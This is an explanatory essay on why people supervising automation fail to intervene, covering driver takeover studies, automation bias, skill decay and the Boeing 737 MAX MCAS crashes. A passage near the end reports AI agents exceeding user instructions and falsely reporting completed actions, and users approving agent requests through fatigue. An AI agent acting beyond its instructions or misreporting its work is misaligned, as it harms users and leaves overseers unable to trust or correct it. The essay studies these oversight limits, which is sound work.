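If the system recognises a limit early enough, its designers can decide how much warning to give. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* reports a simulator study of drivers who had been allowed to sleep. The car raised the reclined backrest and told the driver that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A warning tone sounded every five seconds and then continuously. The car stopped at the end of the 30 seconds, so a driver who did not respond would be in a stationary car, although stopping on a busy road can create a new hazard.

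In a silent failure, the system does not detect that it needs help. The first usable sign may be the obstacle itself or a small change in the car's path, and even an attentive driver may misread it. A car that has failed to detect a stationary vehicle initially behaves like one that is about to brake for it. Suppose the driver in the worked example expects the automation to brake at 5 m/s², which would need 90 m to stop the car. A driver who waits until the car is 90 m from the stationary vehicle before concluding that the automation will not brake has used one of the 2.1 available seconds. If the remaining stages take as long as the takeover times assumed earlier, the share of drivers who brake in time falls from 37 to about 6 per cent.

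Drivers may also be looking away from the road, and supervising automation for long periods makes this more likely. If one driver in five never notices the obstacle, at most 80 per cent can avoid it, however early it becomes visible.

There is much less evidence on silent failures. In *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) point out that participants received a takeover request in 93 per cent of the measurements in the meta-analysis. They contrast this with an analysis in which humans initiated three-quarters of 159,840 disengagements of automated test vehicles. They also note that in the Tesla Autopilot accidents they considered, the automation issued no request because it had not detected the hazard.

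Comparisons within the same study show that a request to take over shortens drivers' response time by about 0.6 seconds on average. The overall averages in the meta-analysis show slower responses with a request (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds), but this difference is probably misleading. Studies without a request tended to use Level 2 automation, where participants were supposed to watch the road, while studies with a request more often gave them something else to do. Comparing responses within the same study avoids much of this problem. Earlier work cited by Eriksson and colleagues also suggests that drivers respond more slowly when assistance suddenly fails, taking 1.1 to 1.5 seconds longer than the roughly one second that drivers of manual cars need to respond to a sudden event.

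Realistic experiments on silent failures are difficult to design. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in a simulated car that overtook other vehicles at 50 km/h. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and participants had to correct it. The researchers told them beforehand that the system might make mistakes that could lead to a collision, and each person did eight of these trials. This suited the study's aim of finding out how much control and responsibility drivers felt they had, but it does not show how long someone would take to notice a first failure after months of uneventful driving.

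A takeover request can also come too late to be useful. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two cars on real roads or tracks. When the cars reached the limits of their steering automation, they requested a takeover on average 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane. The fastest mean takeover time in the meta-analysis was 0.69 seconds, so a driver who waited for the request would have had almost no chance of keeping the car in its lane.

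De Winter and colleagues raise a further objection to relying on takeover requests in emergencies. To give seven seconds' warning of an obstacle at 120 km/h, a car must reliably detect it from 233 m away. They argue that a car capable of this should also be able to brake or steer by itself, and they see no clear reason to hand control to a human in a potentially lethal situation. The objection is weaker for roadworks or motorway exits that the car knows about from a map, because the car can then give 20 seconds' notice or more, and there is little reason to give less.

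The same distinction applies outside driving. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) analyses how control could pass between operators and automation in nuclear plants. The hazards it identifies include automation that requests help too late or not at all, and an operator who takes over without knowing the state of the process. A transfer can also remain incomplete. In 2010, staff at the Arkansas Nuclear One plant did not properly complete a control rod's switch from automatic to manual control, and reactor power rose excessively within about 40 seconds.

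### How far simulator results carry over to roads

About 96 per cent of the studies in the meta-analysis took place in driving simulators, where researchers can stage a collision without hurting anyone. The results might carry over to the road in two ways. A simulator has absolute validity if drivers respond as quickly in it as they do on the road, and relative validity if a change such as adding a distraction has a similar effect in both, even if the response times differ.

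Eriksson and colleagues found that their simulator did not reproduce the takeover times measured on the road (it lacked absolute validity). The median takeover was about 1.5 seconds faster on the motorway, where drivers used a Tesla Model S with Autopilot. Differences in the drivers and controls may explain part of this gap. The motorway drivers had received extra training and had used driver assistance before, and they could switch the automation off with a stalk or the normal controls, while the simulator drivers had to press a button on a touch screen.

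They considered the correlation of 0.97 between takeover times in the two settings strong evidence of relative validity, but they calculated it after sorting both sets of times from shortest to longest. Two sorted lists almost always rise together, so the high correlation shows that the distributions have a similar shape, but not that a distraction or a shorter warning would have the same effect in both settings. The drivers also received a new takeover request every 30 to 45 seconds, with a safety driver beside them on the motorway, so they had little chance to be surprised.

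Takeover times measured in simulators can be too long or too short. Participants may take over more slowly because they know they cannot be hurt. But the experiments are brief. De Winter and colleagues calculated a median driving time of 36 minutes, including practice, which leaves little time to become tired or drowsy. Many participants also take over several times in one session, and the second takeover is about a second faster than the first.

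Measurements from real vehicles are also biased when the drivers are professionals. According to Eriksson and colleagues, Google reported that its test drivers took 0.84 seconds on average to respond to failures on public roads. Those drivers were trained to expect failures and paid to watch for them, so a manufacturer could not use their response time as evidence of how quickly its customers would respond.

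## Why people who supervise automation lose the ability to intervene

Google's test drivers responded quickly to failures partly because they expected them and had trained for them. Most people who supervise automation rarely see failures and get little practice at handling them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this leaves them badly prepared. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, but researchers now also apply her argument to cars and AI software.

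### The tasks that automation leaves behind

Designers who consider operators unreliable try to automate as much of the operators' work as possible, leaving them only the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Bainbridge describes these tasks as an arbitrary collection, often assigned with little thought about how to support the person doing them. Typically the operator has to monitor the automation and, if it stops working properly, take over or call someone more experienced.

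To take over, an operator needs manual skill, knowledge of how the process behaves and an up-to-date picture of its state. Operators acquire all of these by controlling a plant by hand, but not by watching a computer control it. Those who watch are also likely to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual and a lighter workload. Instead, they have less skill, and correcting their own clumsy control actions adds to their work. Bainbridge calls it a paradox that automation gives people a task only someone already controlling the process could do.

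The problem gets worse as automation improves, because operators get less practice when failures are rarer. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also noted a concern that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), restating her argument, points out that hiring unskilled monitors does not help because they would not know what to look for.

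Some operators seem to have understood the risk. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She considered monitoring one of the worst kinds of job because it is boring and carries great responsibility, but gives people no chance to develop or keep the abilities it requires.

### Falling vigilance

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She based this on Norman Mackworth's research on vigilance. In his best-known experiment, people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and reporting its rare double steps. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour but still caught most of them, so Bainbridge overstated the case in calling such monitoring "humanly impossible".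 However, even a moderate decline makes monitoring too unreliable for a safeguard that must work 99 times in 100.

Supervising a car can produce a similar decline. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with Volvo employees on a test track. In the first, 30 people sat behind the wheel of a car that drove itself at up to 70 km/h behind another vehicle. The researchers told them to supervise it and not to use their phones, but the car did not remind them to watch the road. Within half an hour, every participant had looked away for more than two seconds at a time, and 11 had looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds. A car at 70 km/h travels about 155 metres in eight seconds. The longest lapse was almost 40 seconds. One person was asleep when a stationary car appeared ahead, but the test car braked by itself, so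 nobody was in danger.

An old way to keep operators attentive is to make them keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Designers could also add artificial failures to keep operators busy, but she warned that operators would then stop trusting the system.

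Reminders help drivers keep their eyes on the road. In the second experiment, the car displayed a warning when a driver looked away for too long, and none of the 16 participants looked away for more than eight seconds.

### Complacency with automation that usually works

People may also check automation less because it is usually right. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment on this with 80 students. Each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching several gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point.

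Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong advice, but the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong advice about another six.

| Average result per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
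| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid did better overall because it helped them with the 88 ordinary events. But they missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to report, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. They also followed about two-thirds of its wrong recommendations, even though the correct information was on the screen. Skitka calls both kinds of mistake automation bias. An omission error is failing to notice a problem that the automation has not reported, and a commission error is following its wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

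Analysts can badly overestimate how much protection a person supervising automation provides if they measure how well people perform without it. The unaided students caught, on average, 97 per cent of the six unannounced events. If analysts assumed that students with the aid would do equally well, they would underestimate the number of missed events by a factor of nearly 14.

The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, so excessive trust does not fully explain their behaviour. They thought it announced about 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They were also busy with the joystick, which needed constant attention, and may have left the gauges to the aid to save effort. The stakes were low and the participants were not professionals, so the exact error rates may not apply to a cockpit or control room.

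### Loss of situation awareness

Operators need time to develop situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding the relevant parts of what is happening. In the plants Bainbridge described, manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from automation has no time to prepare and must act on minimal information.

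Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank has a slow leak and a controller keeps the level constant by opening the inlet valve further. An operator watching the level sees nothing unusual until the valve is fully open and the level starts to fall. By then, the leak may be too large to manage. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems fail obviously and monitor unusual changes in the variables they control.

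Drivers who lose awareness can act late. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports a simulator experiment in which participants encountered hazards, such as a pedestrian approaching the road, both when driving manually and when supervising automation with their hands off the wheel. In the three events where the hazard developed, they made their first relevant manoeuvre later and came closer to a collision under automation than when driving manually. Most responded proactively when driving manually.

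Where the participants looked does not readily explain the delay. The researchers found only one significant difference in how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, and suspected it was a false positive. The drivers may have seen the hazards in time but been slower to work out what would happen next. The evidence for this is indirect, because drivers may also act late when they understand the situation but expect the car to deal with it.

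The same pattern appears outside driving, in a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 studies from process control, aviation and other supervisory work (cited by Victor and colleagues). Across these studies, more automation improved routine performance, but operators became less aware of the situation and had more difficulty recovering when something went wrong.

### Skill decay

Bainbridge cites studies of process operators who had to move a plant's output to a new level. Experienced operators changed the output smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced operators repeatedly overshot the target in both directions. She argues that experienced operators who spend their time monitoring will come to resemble inexperienced ones, because without practice they lose their sense of how strongly to act and when. An operator who takes over and makes the output fluctuate also has difficulty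 telling whether the fluctuation comes from the fault or from their own actions.

Those studies compared different groups of operators, so they show the value of experience but not how quickly people lose it. More direct evidence comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

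This suggests that even experienced doctors may perform worse without AI after a few months of using it regularly. But the study was observational, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload could account for some of the decline. It also does not show whether the doctors had lost a skill or had become less attentive when the AI was off.

Bainbridge argued that operators' knowledge also fades, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. She added that classroom teaching without practice gives them little they can use in an emergency. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that was impossible, practise on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she argued that training for extreme situations must teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She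 found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

### Drivers who watched the obstacle and still hit it

A person can be alert, skilled and looking in the right direction, but still fail to act because they expect the automation to act. Victor and colleagues tested this in their second and third experiments, with 76 drivers in total. They gave 16 drivers written instructions on the car's limitations and the driver's duty to intervene. The other 60 had half an hour of training, with videos, in which they learned that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer around them. All 76 drivers received reminders if they looked away too much.

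After 30 minutes of almost faultless automated driving, the vehicle in front swerved and revealed either a filled rubbish bag or an inflatable car. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), a more detailed analysis of the same drives, puts the object about 60 metres, or three seconds, away at that point. Drivers could also have seen it briefly about 11 seconds before reaching it. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

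Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object. Almost everyone was looking at the road for the last two seconds, including the drivers who crashed. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not help either. Among the 60 drivers with the fuller training, nine of the 30 who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not have to.

Pipkorn and colleagues used the video recordings to find when each driver first seemed surprised and when they began to steer. They compared drivers who afterwards reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation with those who reported low trust.

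| Drivers | Median first sign of surprise | Median start of steering | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust (46) | 7.6 s before reaching the object | 1.1 s before | 21 |
| Low trust (26) | 7.3 s before | 1.9 s before | 0 |

The four remaining drivers reported medium trust, and none of them crashed. The two groups in the table noticed something unexpected at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers steered 0.8 seconds later, and a car at 70 km/h travels about 16 metres in that time. Some of those who crashed never touched the wheel. In interviews, 95 per cent of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

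Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with a theory that people continually predict what they are about to see and act when the prediction fails. An obstacle looks larger as the car approaches. Drivers who expect to brake themselves treat this as a reason to act, but those who expect the car to brake wait for it to do so. The researchers also cite an experiment that found a similar effect with adaptive cruise control, which automatically keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. When the system failed without warning and the vehicle ahead braked, its users responded later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, who knew they had to brake themselves.

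In these experiments, the drivers seem to have trusted their own experience of the car more than the instructions. The car had driven well for half an hour, and several of those who crashed gave this as a reason for trusting it. One visible failure was not enough to correct that trust. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag 15 minutes later.

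Inattention may also have contributed to the crashes. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a further analysis in which 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed had paid relatively little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half-hour. Drivers also rated their trust after the event, so crashing may have influenced their answers. The situation was artificial, because the participants worked for the manufacturer, there was no other traffic, and a few said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. The 28 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often drivers would crash on public roads.

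Even so, the results undermine the assumption that a driver who is watching the road is ready to intervene. A system that checks only a driver's eyes and hands would have classified most of the drivers who crashed as attentive in the final seconds. Victor and colleagues concluded that manufacturers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakably clear that the driver must always take an active part in driving.

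### Approving what one cannot check

Some supervisors have to approve or reject a machine's output without any independent way of judging it, which Bainbridge regarded as an impossible task. If an organisation uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, the supervisor has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. The computer may also process more factors than a person can, and faster, so the supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

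Suppose a machine is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and its supervisor rejects 5 per cent of its outputs but cannot tell good ones from bad. The supervisor will catch only one error in twenty, and 95 per cent of the rejected outputs will be correct. The records will still show that the supervisor regularly overrules the machine.

Clinicians can be in this position when software recommends a diagnosis or treatment. A doctor who can calculate a drug dose from the patient's weight and kidney function can check the software's recommendation independently. If the software derives the dose from hundreds of measurements in a way that nobody on the ward can reproduce, the doctor can reject an obviously absurd dose but not one that is plausible and wrong. Tom Lawton, a critical-care doctor, and his colleagues have warned that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks", who absorb the legal liability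 for decisions that an AI system has largely shaped. They argue about who is likely to be held responsible, and did not measure how often clinicians approve bad recommendations.

Access to independent information is necessary but does not guarantee that people will use it. Skitka's students had gauges they knew were accurate but still followed most of the wrong advice.

People who supervise AI agents face both problems. An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running programs or sending messages. Many agents ask the user's permission before certain actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that repeated requests cause "approval fatigue", and users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also argue that agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than people can review them,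 and that users may have no practical way to find out why an agent chose a particular action. According to research they cite, experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

Harmful requests may also be very rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a user handles 100 a day, they will see a harmful one about every ten working days. These conditions resemble those in vigilance experiments, except that the harmful request may look much like the others. People can also click "approve" without taking in what they are approving, just as they can fill in a log without taking in what they are recording.

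*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper by Mitchell and colleagues that draws on existing research and users' own accounts. It does not newly measure how often tired users approve harmful actions. Such a measurement would have to count how many harmful requests users stopped, because most requests may deserve approval, so a high approval rate alone would not show fatigue.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) provides some data on whether users notice failures. The researchers identified 4,367 Reddit posts, out of 163,487 from January 2025 to June 2026, that described an agent carrying out a task in a way the user had not wanted. Some agents went beyond their instructions, and others falsely reported completing an action. Seventy-three experienced users then rated failure scenarios. The failures they rated most severe were also those they considered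 hardest to notice, and people who had never experienced a particular failure rated it as less noticeable than those who had.

These results cover what users believe they would notice, without testing whether they could detect the failures in practice. Reddit posts are a poor guide to frequency, because people tend to write about unusual or frustrating experiences. But if users are right that severe failures are the hardest to notice, an approval step will be least effective against them. False reports from the agent make this worse, because a user who relies on its account of its work has no independent source of information.

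More thorough checking is possible but takes time and work. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a user who watched most of an agent's actions and found that the work took several times longer than doing it alone. Bainbridge cited a similar result from 1980, in which a computer aid worsened performance because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. An organisation that adopts an agent to save time therefore has a reason not to want employees to check everything.

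### Whether accountability keeps people alert

Some of these problems depend partly on motivation, which may be a reason for making people responsible. Someone who knows they will have to justify their performance may check the automation more carefully. On this view, naming a responsible person makes the system safer, even if that person cannot prevent every accident.

The best evidence for this is an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000. Participants worked with an imperfect automated aid, as in the earlier student experiment, but the researchers told some of them they would be accountable for particular aspects of their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than those who were not accountable. People therefore have some control over automation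 bias, and having to justify their decisions can reduce it.

The effect was weaker among professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues asked airline pilots to fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or gave misleading information. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other information and made fewer errors.

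Professional pilots may already feel so accountable that an experimenter can do little to increase the feeling. The link between feeling accountable and checking instruments also came from an analysis after the experiment, so it does not establish that one causes the other. Careful pilots may be more likely to do both. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, notes that there has been surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automation.

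Telling people that they are responsible may not be enough to make them feel accountable. The training in the Volvo experiments stressed that the driver was responsible and had to intervene when necessary, yet 16 of the 60 drivers who received it crashed. These drivers did not expect to have to justify their actions, though, so the experiments did not test that form of accountability.

The laboratory experiments also gave participants what they needed to succeed. In the experiment with 80 students, accurate gauges were always in view, a gauge stayed in the red zone for up to ten seconds, and students could respond by pressing one button. They had the information, time and authority to act, so checking more often could prevent most of their errors. A doctor without an independent source of information, or a remote operator without a brake command, cannot make up for what is missing by trying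 harder.

Suppose accountability raises the share of failures that a supervisor notices from 60 to 80 per cent. If there is always enough time to act, the supervisor prevents 80 per cent of the accidents instead of 60. If only one failure in ten leaves enough time, and those failures are as likely to be noticed as the others, an equally diligent supervisor prevents 8 per cent instead of 6, and the other 92 per cent still happen.

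Accountability can also distort decisions when the person lacks information. Someone who fears the consequences of wrongly overriding a machine may accept whatever it recommends, as Woods expected users of expert systems to do. The effect depends on which mistakes the organisation punishes. A nurse who has to explain every departure from the software's advice, but never has to explain following it, has a reason to follow bad advice.

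Bainbridge did not think that motivation or training could make up for a lack of time. She considered a reliable automatic response necessary, whatever it cost, when a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning. She argued that engineers should not build the process if they could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

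## Aviation: assumptions about what pilots can do

Aircraft manufacturers, like carmakers, rate a failure partly by how they expect the person at the controls to respond. Before a new airliner enters service, the manufacturer must show the regulator that dangerous failures will be rare enough. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

### How certification classifies a failure

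Engineers list the ways each system could fail and sort the failures into four classes by their effect on the flight. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be.

| Class | Effect | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew or slightly smaller safety margins | No strict limit |
| Major | Less ability to control the aircraft, less redundancy or more work for the crew | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
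| Hazardous | So much strain that the crew may not perform its tasks accurately or completely | Once in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aircraft and many deaths | Once in a billion |

A failure's class also determines how thoroughly engineers must search for its causes. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the Lion Air 610 crash, by Indonesia's transport-safety committee (KNKT), explains that two of the most thorough methods are required only for Hazardous and Catastrophic failures. One traces the effects of each component's failure, and the other works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

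Engineers rate a failure by its expected effect after the pilots respond, so assuming a response can lower the failure's severity class. Suppose a fault pushes the nose down. If the pilots do nothing, the aircraft will dive into the ground, and the failure is Catastrophic. If the engineers assume that any crew will promptly level the aircraft, the only remaining effect is extra work for the crew, and the failure becomes Major. The fault is then allowed to occur 10,000 times as often.

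If such a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours, the formula for residual risk given earlier implies that pilots must prevent 99.99 per cent of the crashes it would otherwise cause to keep the crash rate down to one in a billion hours. The analysis includes no test of whether pilots can do this. KNKT notes that it leaves human error out of the probabilities, even though manufacturers often rely on the crew to contain the failure.

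### What MCAS did on one faulty sensor

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It worked only when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted. According to KNKT, Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

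The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for up to about ten seconds. The pilots could reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches if the reading was still high. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts nose-down electric trim, but Boeing designed the aircraft so that this did not work while MCAS was operating.

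Boeing limited each MCAS activation to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests showed that the system needed more at low speed. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations were enough to take it to its limit. Boeing did not update all the safety documents, and KNKT concluded that the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, blame business pressure for suppressing much of the safety work. They add that Boeing cited the system's success on a military tanker as sufficient evidence, although the MAX version differed in important ways.

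### What Boeing assumed and tested

Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a Major hazard. Following FAA guidance, its engineers assumed that pilots would easily recognise the stabiliser's movement, respond within three seconds, hold the nose up with the control column and promptly trim away the force on the column. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.81 degrees in three seconds, so a pilot who trimmed within that time would stop it after about a third of its full movement.

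Boeing's pilots assessed the hazard in a simulator that moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, found that these tests left out the other effects of a false sensor reading. In a real flight, the false reading would also trigger the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

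The tests also left out repeated activations. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed these but thought them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to correct each one with trim. The two official accounts differ on how far the stabiliser moved in the tests. The NTSB wrote that Boeing tested the maximum movement and had pilots reassess the hazard after the 2016 redesign. KNKT reported a month later that the simulation went only to 0.6 degrees and never to 2.5.

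Boeing had at least one warning that pilots might take longer than three seconds to respond. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a 2012 simulator test, and had described the result as catastrophic.

The Major rating allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor. KNKT argues that a Hazardous rating would generally have meant using two. KNKT estimated one sensor failure per million hours, ten times the Hazardous limit, but based this on a single failure in the MAX's short time in service. Boeing's longer record for all 737s showed 25 stick-shaker activations, mostly due to sensor faults, in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one in 10 million. That rate is close to the Hazardous limit but far above the Catastrophic one, so the case for a single sensor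 depended heavily on what pilots would do.

### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the stick shaker ran from take-off and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. After 12 activations in 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the crew used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. They turned the trim wheel by hand for the rest of the flight. The captain reported the disagreeing instruments afterwards, but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches.

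The following morning, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610, with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway, and the airspeed and altitude alerts followed within 40 seconds. MCAS first activated about two minutes after take-off, once the flaps were up. The captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, faster than Boeing had assumed. But he did not use the electric trim until MCAS had run for its full ten seconds, and at the second activation he took eight seconds to use it. KNKT explains that the pilots were reacting to the growing force on the column, since they did not know MCAS was causing it.

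The crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off for almost two minutes, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain countered it well enough to hold altitude. Meanwhile, the first officer searched for the unreliable-airspeed checklist. He started to read it nearly four minutes after the captain had first asked for its memorised steps. One step required a stable, trimmed aircraft, which MCAS made impossible. The crew had reported a flight-control problem to air traffic control but had not declared an emergency, and controllers added to the workload by giving eight heading instructions.

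The captain then asked the first officer to fly, without telling him how much nose-up trim the aircraft needed. In the table below, a lower stabiliser value means more nose-down trim. The captain had kept control while the value stayed above 5.

| Seconds after the first officer took control | What happened | Stabiliser position | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | MCAS activates for 8 seconds | Falls from 5.4 to 3.4 | |
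| 14 | He trims nose-up for 1 second | 3.5 | |
| 21 | MCAS activates for 3 seconds, and he trims for 1 | 2.9 | 65 lb (29 kg) |
| 25 | He trims for 4 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 33 | MCAS activates for 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb (37 kg) |
| 42 | He trims for 2 seconds | 1.3 | |
| 49 | MCAS activates for 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb (42 kg) |
| 52 | He trims for 2 seconds while the aircraft descends at more than 10,000 feet per minute | | |
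| 60 | The flight data recording ends | | |

In that minute, he trimmed nose-up for 10 seconds, while MCAS trimmed nose-down for more than 23. The pull on the column peaked at 103 lb, above the regulatory limit of 75 lb for short periods, but did not stop the descent.

KNKT also criticised the crew. The first officer did not know the checklist well, and his training records showed that he had struggled with aircraft handling. The pilots communicated poorly and did not discuss the faults recorded on previous flights. But certification is supposed to allow for average crews, and the crew that had landed safely the day before had also taken minutes to find the remedy.

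### Why a known procedure did not give the crew control

Boeing expected pilots to recognise a runaway stabiliser, for which 737 pilots had a memorised procedure that included the cutout switches. In a typical runaway, the stabiliser keeps moving, but MCAS moved it for a few seconds and paused after the pilots reversed the movement. The stick shaker's noise may also have masked the sound of the trim wheel turning.

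The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. In 2016 Boeing had proposed leaving it out because it worked automatically and, in Boeing's view, required no new procedure, and the FAA agreed. The transition training for the MAX did not revisit the runaway procedure. The alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display, which Lion Air had not. The crew had the switches and the authority to use them, but lacked the information that would have led them to do so.

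### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described what a false angle-of-attack reading could do. The FAA told pilots to use the runaway stabilizer procedure and leave the stabilizer trim switches in the cutout position. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 followed part of this guidance on 10 March 2019, but the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

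The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from preliminary data. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. The stick shaker and several alerts came on. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds. Three seconds later, the captain trimmed nose-up, reversing part of that movement. MCAS activated again five seconds after he stopped. This time he reversed the whole movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first activation. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and used them about 35 seconds after MCAS first activated, according to the timings in Ethiopia's preliminary report.

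The switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim that could have relieved the force on the column. The FAA's directive did include a note that pilots could use electric trim to neutralise this force before using the switches. The first officer tried to turn the trim wheel by hand and said that it was not working. The aircraft was flying very fast with high engine power, and at high speed the force of the air on the tail makes the wheel harder to turn.

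The pilots pulled on the column for about two and a half minutes. Thirty-two seconds before impact, the recorder captured two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had switched the motor back on. MCAS activated five seconds later, and the aircraft pitched into its final dive.

Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed to the crash. Ethiopia's final report named the "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs as the probable cause, as Werfelman (2023) reports in *Uncommanded Inputs*. US and French investigators agreed that the design had contributed but considered pilot error a critical factor too, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* describes some participants who gave the pilots' performance an even greater role.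 The NTSB (2022) published its own comments after Ethiopia left them out of the final report.

Better speed control and earlier trimming might have saved the aircraft. But the certification had relied on crews to manage this failure, and only one of the three crews that faced it at the two airlines landed safely. Three flights are too few to estimate a success rate, but they cast serious doubt on an assumption that crews would almost always intervene successfully.

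### The NTSB's recommendations and what changed

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019, before either investigation had finished, because manufacturers were still using the same assessment process. It asked the FAA to:

- require Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account how all the alerts a failure can trigger affect pilots' recognition and response
- require the same for other US-certified airliners and encourage foreign regulators to consider it
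- develop methods for testing assumptions about pilot responses, then write them into the certification rules
- set design standards for systems that show pilots which action matters most, then require airliners to have such systems.

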